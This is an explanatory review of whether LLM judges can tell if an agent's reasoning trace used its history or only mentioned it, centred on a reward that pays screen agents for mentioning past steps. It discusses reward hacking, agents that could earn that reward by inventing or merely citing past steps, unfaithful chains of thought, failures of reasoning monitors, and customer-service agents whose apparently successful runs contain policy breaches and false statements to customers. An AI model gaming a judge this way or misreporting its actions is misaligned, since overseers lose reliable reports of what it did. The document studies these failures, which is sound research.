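# Can an LLM judge tell whether a reasoning trace used its history or only mentioned it?

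## What is the judge asked to confirm, and why does anyone want to know?

A history-use judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads another model's written reasoning and decides whether that reasoning used earlier context. Developers can use its verdicts to evaluate models that work over many steps, and some use them as a training signal. People usually want to know how the other model reached its decision, but the judge sees only text.

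### An agent that has already set the filter

The model being judged is often an *agent*, a language model that uses a phone, a browser or other tools to work through a task one action at a time. Each action may change the environment, and the agent then receives a new observation, such as a screenshot or search result, before choosing its next action. Its *history* is the earlier context available to it when it chooses, such as past actions, conversation turns, stored memories and retrieved documents. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that many agents write before they act.

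*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for agents that operate apps and websites. Past screenshots take a lot of computation to process, so the agent gets a written list of its completed actions, with the goal and the current screen. It then writes a trace and names one action, such as a click at a given point.

Suppose a shopping agent's goal is to buy the cheapest black running shoes in size 42. Its history shows that it has already searched for black running shoes and set the size filter to 42. Now it must choose its next click.

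Suppose first that the shop's app hides active filters. The screen shows a list of shoes, a "Filter" button and a button for "Price: low to high", with no sign that a size filter is on. The agent writes:

> The user wants size 42. I have already set the size filter, so I should not open the filter panel again. I will click "Price: low to high".

Without the record of the earlier step, this agent would have gone back to the filter panel. The remark rules out a repeated click.

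Now change one detail. The app displays a label, "Size: 42", above the list. The agent writes:

> I have already set the size filter. The shoes are not in price order yet. I will click "Price: low to high".

Here the agent would have made the same click from the screen alone, because the label carries the same information as the history. The sentence about the filter is true but makes no difference to the click. A judge that looks for a reference to an earlier action will find one in both traces.

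The example works because it stipulates what each agent would have done otherwise. A reader with only the first trace could not rule out that the agent clicks the price button after every search and would have written something suitable regardless.

The same difficulty arises in tasks that don't involve screens. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's choice as $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q})$. The action at step $t$ is a function of the current observation, whatever the agent retrieves from memory, and the task. Memory is an input, but a function can return the same value whatever one of its inputs is. The survey covers memory within a single task and memory that carries over between tasks, as in a personalised chatbot. Suppose a user tells such a chatbot in March that she is vegetarian, and in June asks for something to cook for friends. The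 trace mentions her earlier remark, and the chatbot proposes a lentil curry. The memory may well have affected that choice. If she had asked for a lentil curry, the same memory would have changed at most a detail of the recipe, such as the stock.

The same question arises when a model cites documents. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of texts and places the results in the model's context before it answers. If the model cites one of those texts for the boiling point of ethanol, it may have taken the figure from the text, or it may have known the figure from training and cited a text that matched.

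### Judges and rewards

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. LLM judges were appealing because human ratings were slow and expensive, and no simple program could mark open-ended answers. The paper describes judges that compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade against a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

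That figure is about which chatbot answer people liked better. People can report their own preferences, so the judge's answers can be checked against those reports, but nobody can report in the same way whether an agent's click depended on its history.

To see how a verdict enters training, one needs the idea of a reward. In reinforcement learning a model produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a common form for a reward that comes from a judge:

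$$r(x, o) = w \cdot \mathbb{I}[z = \text{True}]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $o$ the model's output, $z$ the judge's True or False verdict on a stated criterion, and $w$ the weight the designer gave that criterion. If the criterion is "the reasoning takes earlier actions into account", the agent earns $w$ whenever the judge answers True. Wang and colleagues include roughly this kind of reward when training a screen agent.

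Such a reward grades the process. The alternative is to grade the outcome, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the two side by side. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps,

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}),$$

where $z_{1:t}$ now stands for the steps up to and including step $t$. For the shopping agent, an outcome check looks at the shoes in the basket. A process check might look at the clicks, which the log records, or at the reasoning before each click. These are quite different objects to grade: the log settles whether the agent set the filter, and it leaves open why the agent did not set it again.

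### Why developers look past the final answer

An agent can reach a right result through a bad process. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents told to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. One sorts the results by price and picks the first, while the other skips the sorting and picks a mouse more or less at random. Both runs end on a purchase confirmation that shows a wireless mouse, so an evaluator that sees only the last screen passes both. *ProBench* therefore also gives its evaluator a description of the agent's operations.

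Customer-service agents show the same gap on a larger scale. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated retail and airline tasks. Of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes, between 27% and 78% contained a violation of procedure, such as a breach of company policy or a false statement to the customer about the policy. GPT-5 was the judge, so any mistakes it made affect these figures, and a manual review of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark itself.

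Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured something similar in arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems in several ways. One version learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned by imitating solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the first version and 22.3% for the second. Human annotators then read the solutions that had reached the right answer, and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. The annotators did not agree very closely. The 19.8% figure drops to 7.9% if both raters must see an error, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The difference between the versions is therefore suggestive at best, but there is stronger evidence that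 some correct answers came with incorrect steps.

Outcome rewards are also sparse. If the shopping agent makes fifteen clicks and buys the wrong shoes, it gets a single zero, which doesn't show which click went wrong. Scoring individual steps gives the training algorithm more information, but the scorer is usually a trained model. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such scorers can be biased or badly calibrated, and they are open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever scores well instead of what the designer wanted. An outcome check with a trustworthy verifier is much harder to game.

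Developers have started grading reasoning anyway. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to judge agents' reasoning. Its numerical scores supplement rule-based rewards.

History is of particular interest because agents redo things they have already done, and this failure is easy to observe. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets an identical result. On a benchmark of tool-use tasks called CodeGym, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history in context. When the system compressed the history into summaries to save space, the figure rose to 57.3%. Missing history does not explain all of this, since in about a quarter of the compressed runs the agent repeated a call that was still verbatim in its context.

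Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. Hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so this gap doesn't show that better use of history means more finished tasks. Chen and colleagues' training results are mixed on whether it does. They cut looping in Qwen3-8B from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate barely rose, from 25.1% to 25.9%. In the larger Qwen3-32B, a smaller cut in looping, from 38.5% to 12.9%, came with a rise in success from 37.7% to 44.8%.

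An agent can also repeat an action because of a gap in perception rather than a failure to consult the record. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that in 29 of 100 sampled runs, a web agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page stayed unchanged. The paper's diagnosis is that the agent misses its target and fails to notice that the click had no effect.

A simple program can detect these loops, and Chen and colleagues needed no LLM judge for their training. The case for a judge therefore depends on what such a program misses, such as an assistant that ignores the March remark about vegetarian food without repeating any action. Developers would also like to encourage reasoning like the example in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), in which an agent that has clicked one link three times notes in its trace that nothing happened, and then clicks a different one. Again, the trace is not enough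 to establish whether the observation caused the agent to change links.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

The vocabulary for this problem is older than LLM judges. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) 
separates two qualities of an explanation that researchers had tended to confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. One of the paper's examples is a system with an extra component that writes explanations and is trained on explanations written by people. The component will learn to produce the kind of thing people write, but nothing in that training ties its text to the system's decision.

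They concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. Human approval of an explanation measures its plausibility.

This argument seems to carry over to an LLM judge, which has the same text a human reader would have and no view of the computation behind it. If convincing traces are mostly faithful, a judge of plausibility would often be right about faithfulness too, but whether they are is an empirical question that asking another reader will not settle. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case that shows how such a correlation can mislead, in which a system "explains" its output by highlighting random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system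 than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

A reasoning trace has one advantage over explanations written afterwards, because the model writes it before acting and the text is then part of the input from which the model produces the action. This does not guarantee that the trace is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg addressed a similar assumption about attention weights (numbers that set how strongly a model draws on each part of its input), which researchers took to be a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. They held that a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same tests as any other.

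Grading a mathematical proof is a task where reading the text is enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, using scores from human experts, and then used its grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. Their judge can be wrong, and early in the project it could earn full marks for a correct score while citing errors that the proof did not contain. But a proof's validity depends only on its text, so an expert can check the grade by reading the proof. Whether the shopping agent's click depended on the filter record is a fact about the agent, so reading the trace is not enough to settle it.

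Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input where it departs from the model's process. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The shopping agent, for example, may use its history when the app hides the filter but not when the label is showing, perhaps within the same run, and write the same sentence both times.

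## How does a reward for remembering earlier steps work in practice?

Wang and colleagues trained a small agent to operate phones and websites, and part of its reward came from a judge that scored its use of history. Their November 2025 paper includes the reward formula and the judge's full prompt, so readers can work out how much reward the agent received and what it had to write to get it.

### Agents that ignore the record

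The screen agents that Wang and colleagues examined received a list of completed actions but wrote as if the list were not there. In one example, the user wants to find a nearby gym in the navigation app Waze and then book an Uber to it. The history shows that the agent has already typed the gym's name into Uber's "Where to?" bar and confirmed it as the destination. In its trace, however, the agent returns to the goal of locating a gym, and it scrolls down. After training with their method, History-Aware Reasoning (HAR), the agent writes "Based on the history operations, I've already entered 'Troyan CrossFit'" and clicks "Choose UberX".

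Uber normally offers ride types only after the user has picked a destination, so an agent could have chosen that button from the screen alone. Another of their examples is harder to explain without the history. The agent is on the phone's home screen, partway through a task that involves several apps. It notes that it has already viewed the weather and opens Tumblr to send an invitation, which is the right step. Given the same step, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model more than twenty times its size, opens Chrome to look for a hiking trail. A home screen looks much the same before and after checking the weather, so without the history an agent would have to guess which app to open next.

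Wang and colleagues write that many of the agent's errors came from neglecting earlier steps, but they give no count and based this diagnosis largely on reading failed cases. An agent can use earlier steps without mentioning them, so a trace that leaves them out does not establish that the action ignored them. Wang and colleagues did not test for *causal use*, meaning whether the action would have changed with a different history.

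### Warm-up, guidelines and two rounds of practice

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an open model with about three billion parameters that reads both images and text. In a warm-up stage, they trained it to imitate examples. About 24,000 of these taught it to understand screens and find a described element on them. In another 58,000, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote out reasoning for steps in recorded tasks, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the right action.

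The teacher also wrote 100,000 one-sentence summaries of single actions. The agent needs to be able to write such summaries because its history is made of them. In the sample script on the *HAR-GUI-3B* model card, the agent summarises each action after choosing it, and the script copies only the last four summaries into the next prompt. At the eleventh step of a takeaway order, the agent would have no record of the first six steps.

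The warm-up probably did little to fix the original problem of treating each screen in isolation. Wang and colleagues say the teacher itself does this, so the traces it wrote for the smaller model to copy would tend to have the same fault.

They next ran the warmed-up agent on recorded tasks and collected the steps it got wrong. For each step, the teacher received the agent's trace, its wrong action and the correct one, and wrote up to three short guidelines without revealing the correct action. For the shopping agent, a guideline might be "Check which filters you have already applied before you open the filter panel."

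The agent then went through two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used 15,000 of the failed steps. At each one, the agent saw the goal, the history, the screen, its failed attempt and the guidelines. The paper's term for this setup is a "reflection scenario". The agent had to explain its earlier mistake, write a new trace and choose a new action.

The second round removed the guidelines because nobody supplies them when the agent is in actual use. It also removed the failed attempt. It mixed 15,000 hard steps with 15,000 exercises in locating elements on a screen, because training on whole tasks alone had made the agent worse at finding them. The memory reward applied to task steps in both rounds.

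### What each response earns

The reward for a response is

$$r = r^{\text{format}} \times (r^{\text{action}} + \gamma \, r^{\text{memory}}), \qquad \gamma = 0.2.$$

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, so a badly laid out response earns nothing. For actions without screen coordinates, such as going back or scrolling down, the action term is 1 if the action matches the recorded solution and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, which the authors call the Memory-Augmented Reward, is 1 if the judge answers yes. A correctly formatted response can therefore earn four amounts:

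| Action | Judge's verdict on the trace | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 + 0.2 × 1 | 1.2 |
| Right | No | 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | No | 0 + 0.2 × 0 | 0 |

The agent receives the 0.2 reward even when its action is wrong. For example, if the shopping agent writes that it has already set the size filter and then leaves the shop for the phone's home screen, it still receives 0.2 if the judge detects the remark.

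Clicks are more complicated, and they matter because agents click so often. Let $d$ be the distance in pixels between the agent's click and the recorded one, and let $d_{\text{norm}}$ be the same distance after dividing the horizontal coordinates by the screen's width and the vertical ones by its height. Then

$$r^{\text{action}} = \begin{cases} 1 + \max(0,\ 1 - d/40) & \text{if } d_{\text{norm}} \le 0.1 \\ \max(0,\ 1 - d/200) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

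A perfect click scores 2, or 2.2 with a mention of history. Within 40 pixels of the target, a mention adds as much to the reward as clicking eight pixels closer. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, a click that misses the target by 150 pixels to one side still scores 0.25, or 0.45 with a mention.

These weights protect the agent's main task reasonably well. For actions without coordinates, a correct action with no mention of earlier steps always earns more than a wrong action that includes a mention, so the agent cannot gain by giving up a correct action to make one.

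There is also an argument for giving the bonus when the action is wrong. The agent trains on steps it has already failed, and early on it may fail every attempt at some of them. If the action has no coordinates, the action term is then zero for every attempt and the training algorithm can't learn from it, but the memory term may still differ between attempts. Wang and colleagues don't make this argument, although they do say they wanted to use more of the information in each response. In these cases, however, mentioning history is the only thing the agent learns to do more of, because the algorithm compares attempts at the same step with one another.

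The formula also applies the memory bonus when the history doesn't matter, such as at a step where the screen contains everything the agent needs. Wang and colleagues present their method as flexible about when the agent uses history. Only some guidelines refer to earlier actions, so the agent gets a reminder where its mistake called for one. But only the guidelines provide this flexibility, and they are absent in the second round.

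### What the judge reads

The judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open text model released in April 2025. Wang and colleagues preferred it to a fixed rule because an agent can refer to the same earlier action in many ways. For example, a search for "size filter" would miss "I've narrowed this down to 42s".

The paper describes what the judge should look for in several ways. The stated goal is to find out whether the trace includes the agent's "logical analysis of previous interactions", but the reward's definition requires only that the trace contain historical information. In the prompt, the judge must decide whether the agent's thinking "directly contains the previously completed interaction information" in the list of past actions. The next sentence of the prompt has the judge answer yes, with a reason, "if it has been considered".

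These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same trace. For example, "I have already set the size filter. I will click the menu." contains historical information but no analysis of it, and a reader cannot tell whether the agent considered the filter when it chose the menu. In "The list only has size 42, so sorting by price will put the cheapest pair first," the agent reasons from the result of an earlier action without mentioning the action. The judge should answer no for this second trace on a strict reading of "directly contains", but could answer yes if the standard is "considered".

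The wording also leaves unclear how much history is enough. If the list has four past actions and the trace refers to one of them, the judge has to decide whether the trace contains "the" interaction information. The instruction to check whether the trace contains this information is the more explicit of the two and the easier to apply, so the judge most likely rewarded any recognisable reference to a past action. This is an inference from the prompt, since the paper doesn't include a set of verdicts to check it against.

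The judge receives the list of past actions and the agent's output, but not the user's goal, the screenshot, the correct action or the guidelines. It therefore has little basis for deciding whether an earlier action matters for the rest of the task. Without the screenshot, it also cannot tell whether the screen already showed the agent the same fact, as the "Size: 42" label did in the shopping example.

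The judge can at least compare the trace with the list of past steps and deny the bonus to an agent that claims a step it never took. This check is useful in training because an agent could otherwise earn the bonus by inventing past steps.

Even on that job, nobody outside the project can tell how well the judge did, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison between its verdicts and human labels. They also don't report how often it answered yes before and after training, which would at least have shown whether the reward changed what the agent wrote. Both successful traces described above begin with "Based on the history", a phrase that would make judging easy, but two hand-picked examples are too few to show that the agent usually writes this way.

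A reward for mentioning earlier steps can help training even if it doesn't accurately measure whether the agent used its history. The trace feeds into the action, so an agent that has just written "I have already set the size filter" may be less likely to open the filter panel again, whatever made it write the sentence. Rewarding mentions could therefore increase the use of history as a side effect, even if the judge recognises only mentions. This mechanism is plausible, but testing it requires checking the agent's actions rather than the judge's verdicts.

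### Did the trained agent do better?

The agent trained with a reward for remembering earlier steps performed better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. On AITW, a collection of recorded tasks on Android phones, it chose the right action at 70.2% of steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it started from, reached 65.4% after the same final training on that benchmark, and the best competitor, a larger agent called MP-GUI, reached 69.2%. The gap was wider on GUI-Odyssey, whose tasks often run across several apps, where the agent scored 62.31%, compared with 46.14% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 58.39% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

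Some of the advantage may come from earlier training on similar material. The warm-up examples included traces and action summaries from AITW, GUI-Odyssey and the web benchmark Mind2Web. The plain Qwen model had no such warm-up before its final training.

The authors' own test set avoids this problem. They collected 415 tasks in Chinese mini-programs inside the payment app Alipay and ran every model on them without further training. If better memory explains the agent's progress, one might expect the largest gains on the longest tasks, and the results fit that expectation only in part:

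| Type of task | Average steps | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, steps right | HAR agent, steps right | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeout | 10.11 | 51.21% | 82.76% | 31.55 |
| Repast | 9.49 | 62.01% | 77.69% | 15.68 |
| Insurance | 4.98 | 50.51% | 69.19% | 18.68 |
| Finance | 4.82 | 57.08% | 76.50% | 19.42 |

The takeout tasks gain by far the most, but restaurant tasks of nearly the same length gain the least. The apps differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

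Completing whole tasks remained difficult. The agent completed 24.30% of the takeout tasks from start to finish, compared with 17.65% for the 72-billion-parameter teacher and none for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On the finance tasks, the teacher completed 57.43% and the agent 35.60%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the memory reward, because the finished agent differs from its competitors in many ways. Isolating it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method and measures the effect. Wang and colleagues trained their main comparison model with the warm-up and then with ordinary reinforcement learning using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm they also used for HAR. A variant of this model was also instructed to pay attention to the history.

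| Model | AITW | Mind2Web | ScreenSpot (locating elements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no further training | 35.8 | 30.2 | not reported |
| Warm-up, then plain GRPO | 56.7 | 51.6 | 69.5 |
| The same, told to attend to history | 54.4 | 49.7 | not reported |
| Full HAR | 61.6 | 56.6 | 83.3 |

The warm-up and plain GRPO raised the AITW score by 20.9 points, and full HAR added another 4.9. After final training on the benchmark itself, HAR's lead over plain GRPO shrank to 2.3 points (70.2 versus 67.9).

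The memory reward could have contributed to those extra points, but so could two other changes. The plain GRPO model lacked the memory reward, the reflection scenario with its guidelines, and the element-locating exercises mixed into the second round. Wang and colleagues removed all three together and report no run that leaves out only the memory reward.

The ScreenSpot scores in the last column suggest another explanation for HAR's lead. Plain GRPO made the agent much worse at locating elements on the screen, lowering its score from 81.9 after the warm-up to 69.5, whereas full HAR finished at 83.3. An agent that picks the right button but clicks beside it still gets the step wrong. The exercises in locating elements might therefore account for much of HAR's lead on AITW and Mind2Web, and the published figures would look the same if the memory reward had contributed nothing.

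The instruction to attend to history slightly lowered scores, by 2.3 points on AITW and 1.9 on Mind2Web. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's way of reasoning should develop through training rather than be imposed in a prompt. They may be right, but they also report that this model still showed weak memory in its reasoning afterwards. Without a count of how often each model mentioned its history, one can't tell whether the instruction produced extra mentions that didn't help or the agent largely ignored it.

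### Rewards that depend on what happens next

The Memory-Augmented Reward seems to have attracted little discussion. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the HAR paper in passing as an example of history-aware reasoning, but neither adopts nor criticises its reward. The *FocusMem* system compresses past interactions into a few numerical vectors and trains a filter to keep out memories that look irrelevant to the current step. *HiconAgent*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 computer-vision conference, varies the length of the history an agent sees during training. It gives distraction by irrelevant information as one reason for not supplying the full record. Both projects treat some history as unhelpful, while the HAR formula rewards a mention of any past action.

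A different reward for the handling of history had appeared a month before the HAR paper. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Rise*, trained an agent that writes a running summary of its progress after each action. To score a summary, they look at what the agent does with it on the next screen:

$$r^{h} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the current action is wrong} \\ \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{k} r^{\text{action}}_{j} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

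Here the agent makes $k$ attempts at the next step with the new summary in its prompt, and $r^{\text{action}}_{j}$ is the action reward for attempt $j$. No LLM judge is involved, and the agent gets no history reward if its action is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested this reward by itself. With a two-billion-parameter model, adding it raised the AITW score from 70.7 to 71.1, a small gain that could be noise from a single training run. A useless summary can also earn the full reward, because the agent will succeed with almost any summary if the next screen makes the right action obvious.

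Comparing attempts with and without memory would address that. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a structured record of what it has collected, what is still pending and which constraints apply. During training, its developers compare runs with and without this memory and include a penalty for memory use in the reward, so the agent learns when the record is worth consulting. A shopping agent with the "Size: 42" label in view should do equally well either way, so consulting its memory would only lower its reward. Under the HAR formula, the same agent would earn an extra 0.2 for mentioning the filter.

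## What separates using history from mentioning it?

When the shopping agent mentions its size filter while a "Size: 42" label is in view, people can reasonably disagree about whether it used its history. They disagree partly because "use" can refer to at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

### Mention, textual support and causal use

Let $H$ be the history, $R$ the reasoning trace and $A$ the action. The trace *mentions* an item of $H$ if it quotes, paraphrases or refers to that item. Anyone with the trace and the record can check this.

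*Textual support* also requires the argument in $R$ to need the item as a premise for its conclusion. A reader can test for this by deleting the item and checking whether the rest still leads to the action. In "I have already set the size filter, so I should not open the filter panel again", the conclusion no longer follows once the first clause is deleted. The same item gives no textual support in "I have already set the size filter. The shoes are not in price order yet, so I will sort them", because the second sentence is enough to justify sorting.

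Citations can fail the same test. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The system answers that in the novel *The Choice* she is in a coma for three months. It cites documents for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", which is the part that answers the question.

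To claim *causal use* is to claim that the agent would have acted differently, or at least with different probabilities, if the item had been different. The three claims get harder to check in this order, but causal use does not require the other two, since an agent can act on an item it never mentions. Wallat and colleagues combine them, calling a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. That works for citations, which are explicit, but as a general definition of use it would exclude items an agent acts on without mentioning them.

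An LLM judge can separate mention from textual support reasonably well. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash read traces from tasks such as medical diagnosis. It labelled each fact in the prompt as not mentioned, merely mentioned, or "influential", meaning that the trace actively reasons with it. The middle label was necessary because models often restate all of a patient's details and then ignore most of them. On 498 labels the judge agreed with the researchers between 93% and 95% of the time. Despite its name, the "influential" label records textual support, and the researchers measured actual influence separately. (The judge prompt for the HAR screen agent ran these levels together.)

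### Causal use as a difference between probabilities

For a particular action $a$ and two versions of the history, $h$ and $h'$, the effect of the history is

$$P(A = a \mid do(H = h)) - P(A = a \mid do(H = h')).$$

The first term is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when we set its history to $h$. The second is the same probability with $h'$. If the difference is nonzero for some action, the agent's decision depends on whatever distinguishes the two histories.

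The $do$ matters because, in ordinary logs, agents that have set a size filter usually face a different screen from agents that haven't. Comparing their clicks would mix the effect of the record with the effect of the screen. With $do(H = h')$, a researcher edits the agent's record and leaves the goal, the screen and the model unchanged. The shop's filter stays on, and only the agent's information about it changes.

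The choice of $h'$ determines what the comparison tests. Deleting the entry "Set size filter to 42" tests whether the entry matters at all, while changing 42 to 43 tests whether the specific number matters. An agent might ignore the wrong number but open the filter panel when the entry is missing.

Effects of exactly zero are also rare, because almost any edit to a prompt slightly shifts a language model's probabilities. Bürger and colleagues set aside effects below 0.08, partly because of statistical noise and partly because an effect of 0.01 may only mean that a fact changed the outcome of a close decision.

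### Two routes from the history to the action

The history can influence the agent's action by shaping the reasoning trace. It can also influence the action directly, because it is still in the agent's context when the agent chooses.

```
      ┌─────────────────────────────┐
      │                             ▼
 H (history) ───► R (trace) ───► A (action)
```

In a much-cited 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, features of the question changed the models' answers, and no trace mentioned them. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as a test and rejection of a simpler picture with no upper arrow, in which everything passes through the written reasoning.

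Both arrows appear in the arithmetic. If $P(r \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent writes trace $r$ with history $h$, and $P(a \mid h, r)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$, then

$$P(A = a \mid do(H = h)) = \sum_r P(r \mid h)\, P(a \mid h, r).$$

The history enters twice, once in what the agent writes and once in what it does after writing.

Statisticians call separating such routes causal mediation analysis. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains it with a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease the drug treats. The total effect compares treated with untreated patients, including any effect of the aspirin. The *natural direct effect* is the change from no treatment if patients got the drug but took only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The *natural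 indirect effect* is the change if they didn't get the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have with it. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland had defined such effects in 1992 and called them "pure".

For the shopping agent, let $h$ be the record with the filter entry and $h'$ the record without it. The direct effect gives the agent the full record together with a trace it would have written without the entry:

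$$\text{direct} = \sum_r P(r \mid h')\,[P(a \mid h, r) - P(a \mid h', r)].$$

The indirect effect leaves the entry out of the record but supplies a trace written with it:

$$\text{indirect} = \sum_r [P(r \mid h) - P(r \mid h')]\,P(a \mid h', r).$$

Pearl notes that experiments on people generally can't measure the natural direct effect without further assumptions, because researchers would need to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can save a trace and paste it into a different prompt.

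The total effect defines causal use, and the direct and indirect effects need not add up to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent clicks "Price: low to high" with probability 0.10 if it has neither the filter entry nor a trace that reflects it, 0.90 if it has either one, and 0.95 if it has both. The total effect is 0.85, but the direct and indirect effects are 0.80 each. Now suppose the agent needs both, so the probability is 0.95 with both and 0.10 otherwise. The total effect is still 0.85, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero. An experiment that tests each route separately can therefore find no effect even though the agent depends heavily on its history.

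### The same click in four versions

Suppose the app hides its active filters, so the screen doesn't show that the agent has set the size. The table uses invented probabilities to compare four agents that differ in whether they mention the filter and whether their click depends on it.

| Agent | What it writes with the full record | Clicks "Price: low to high" with the filter entry | Clicks it without the entry | Difference |
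|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions and uses | "I have already set the size filter, so I will sort by price." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Mentions, does not use | "I have already set the size filter, so I will sort by price." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Uses silently | "Sorting by price will put the cheapest pair first." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Neither | "Sorting by price will put the cheapest pair first." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

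The agents with a difference of zero sort by price after every search, whatever their record contains. The others open the filter panel if they find no record of having set the size.

A judge that checks whether a trace mentions the filter will be right about the agent that mentions and uses it and the agent that does neither. It will give *false credit*, a verdict of "used" for a decision that did not depend on the history, to the agent that mentions the filter but would have sorted anyway. It will also miss the agent that uses the filter without mentioning it. Checking for textual support instead of mention gives the same verdicts here, because the filter sentence is a proper premise in both traces that contain it.

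### Cases that strain the definitions

Agents sometimes mention history only to set it aside. Suppose the user asked for size 41 and then corrected it to 42, and the agent writes, "The user first said 41, but the latest message says 42." It would probably have chosen the same shoes without the first message, so the trace mentions that message but the choice doesn't depend on it. Another agent, whose record shows that a discount code failed, writes, "That code did not work last time, so I will check out without it." This agent also rejects something, but it does so because of its history, and without the record it would have entered the code again.

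An item that is used silently can still affect the answer through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a line that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and computed the hints' direct and indirect effects in traces that did not mention them. For three small Llama and Gemma models on three sets of questions, the professor's hint had an indirect effect reliably above zero, meaning that some of its influence on the answer passed through the trace. The LLM that sorted the traces had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the supposedly silent traces probably did mention the hint. Still, the result fits an idea in the forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, that unstated information can influence many small choices in a trace, each of which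 looks plausible by itself.

The visible "Size: 42" label raises a harder problem. If the agent can learn the size from either the record or the screen, deleting the record changes nothing, so the difference in probabilities is zero. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that two causes are present and either would have been enough. Even if the agent took the size from its record, the definition of causal use counts the record as unused because the agent would have read the label otherwise. This is a limitation if one wants to know what information the agent's computation drew on.

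Bürger and colleagues deal with it by claiming only a minimum. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the answer with the fact present and $p_0$ the probability without it. The smallest share of those answers that the fact must have influenced is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

In their example, a model always reaches the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value, and reaches it half the time without. The minimum share of cases in which the model relied on the value is 0.5, but it may have relied on it in every case, since the probabilities would be the same. For the shopping agent that uses a hidden filter, the minimum is 0.85/0.95, or about 89% of its price clicks. When the label is in view, the minimum falls to zero, so the true share could be anything.

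A researcher could hide the label as well and see whether the record starts to matter. If it did, that would show that the agent can use its record when it has to, but not where it got the size when both sources were available.

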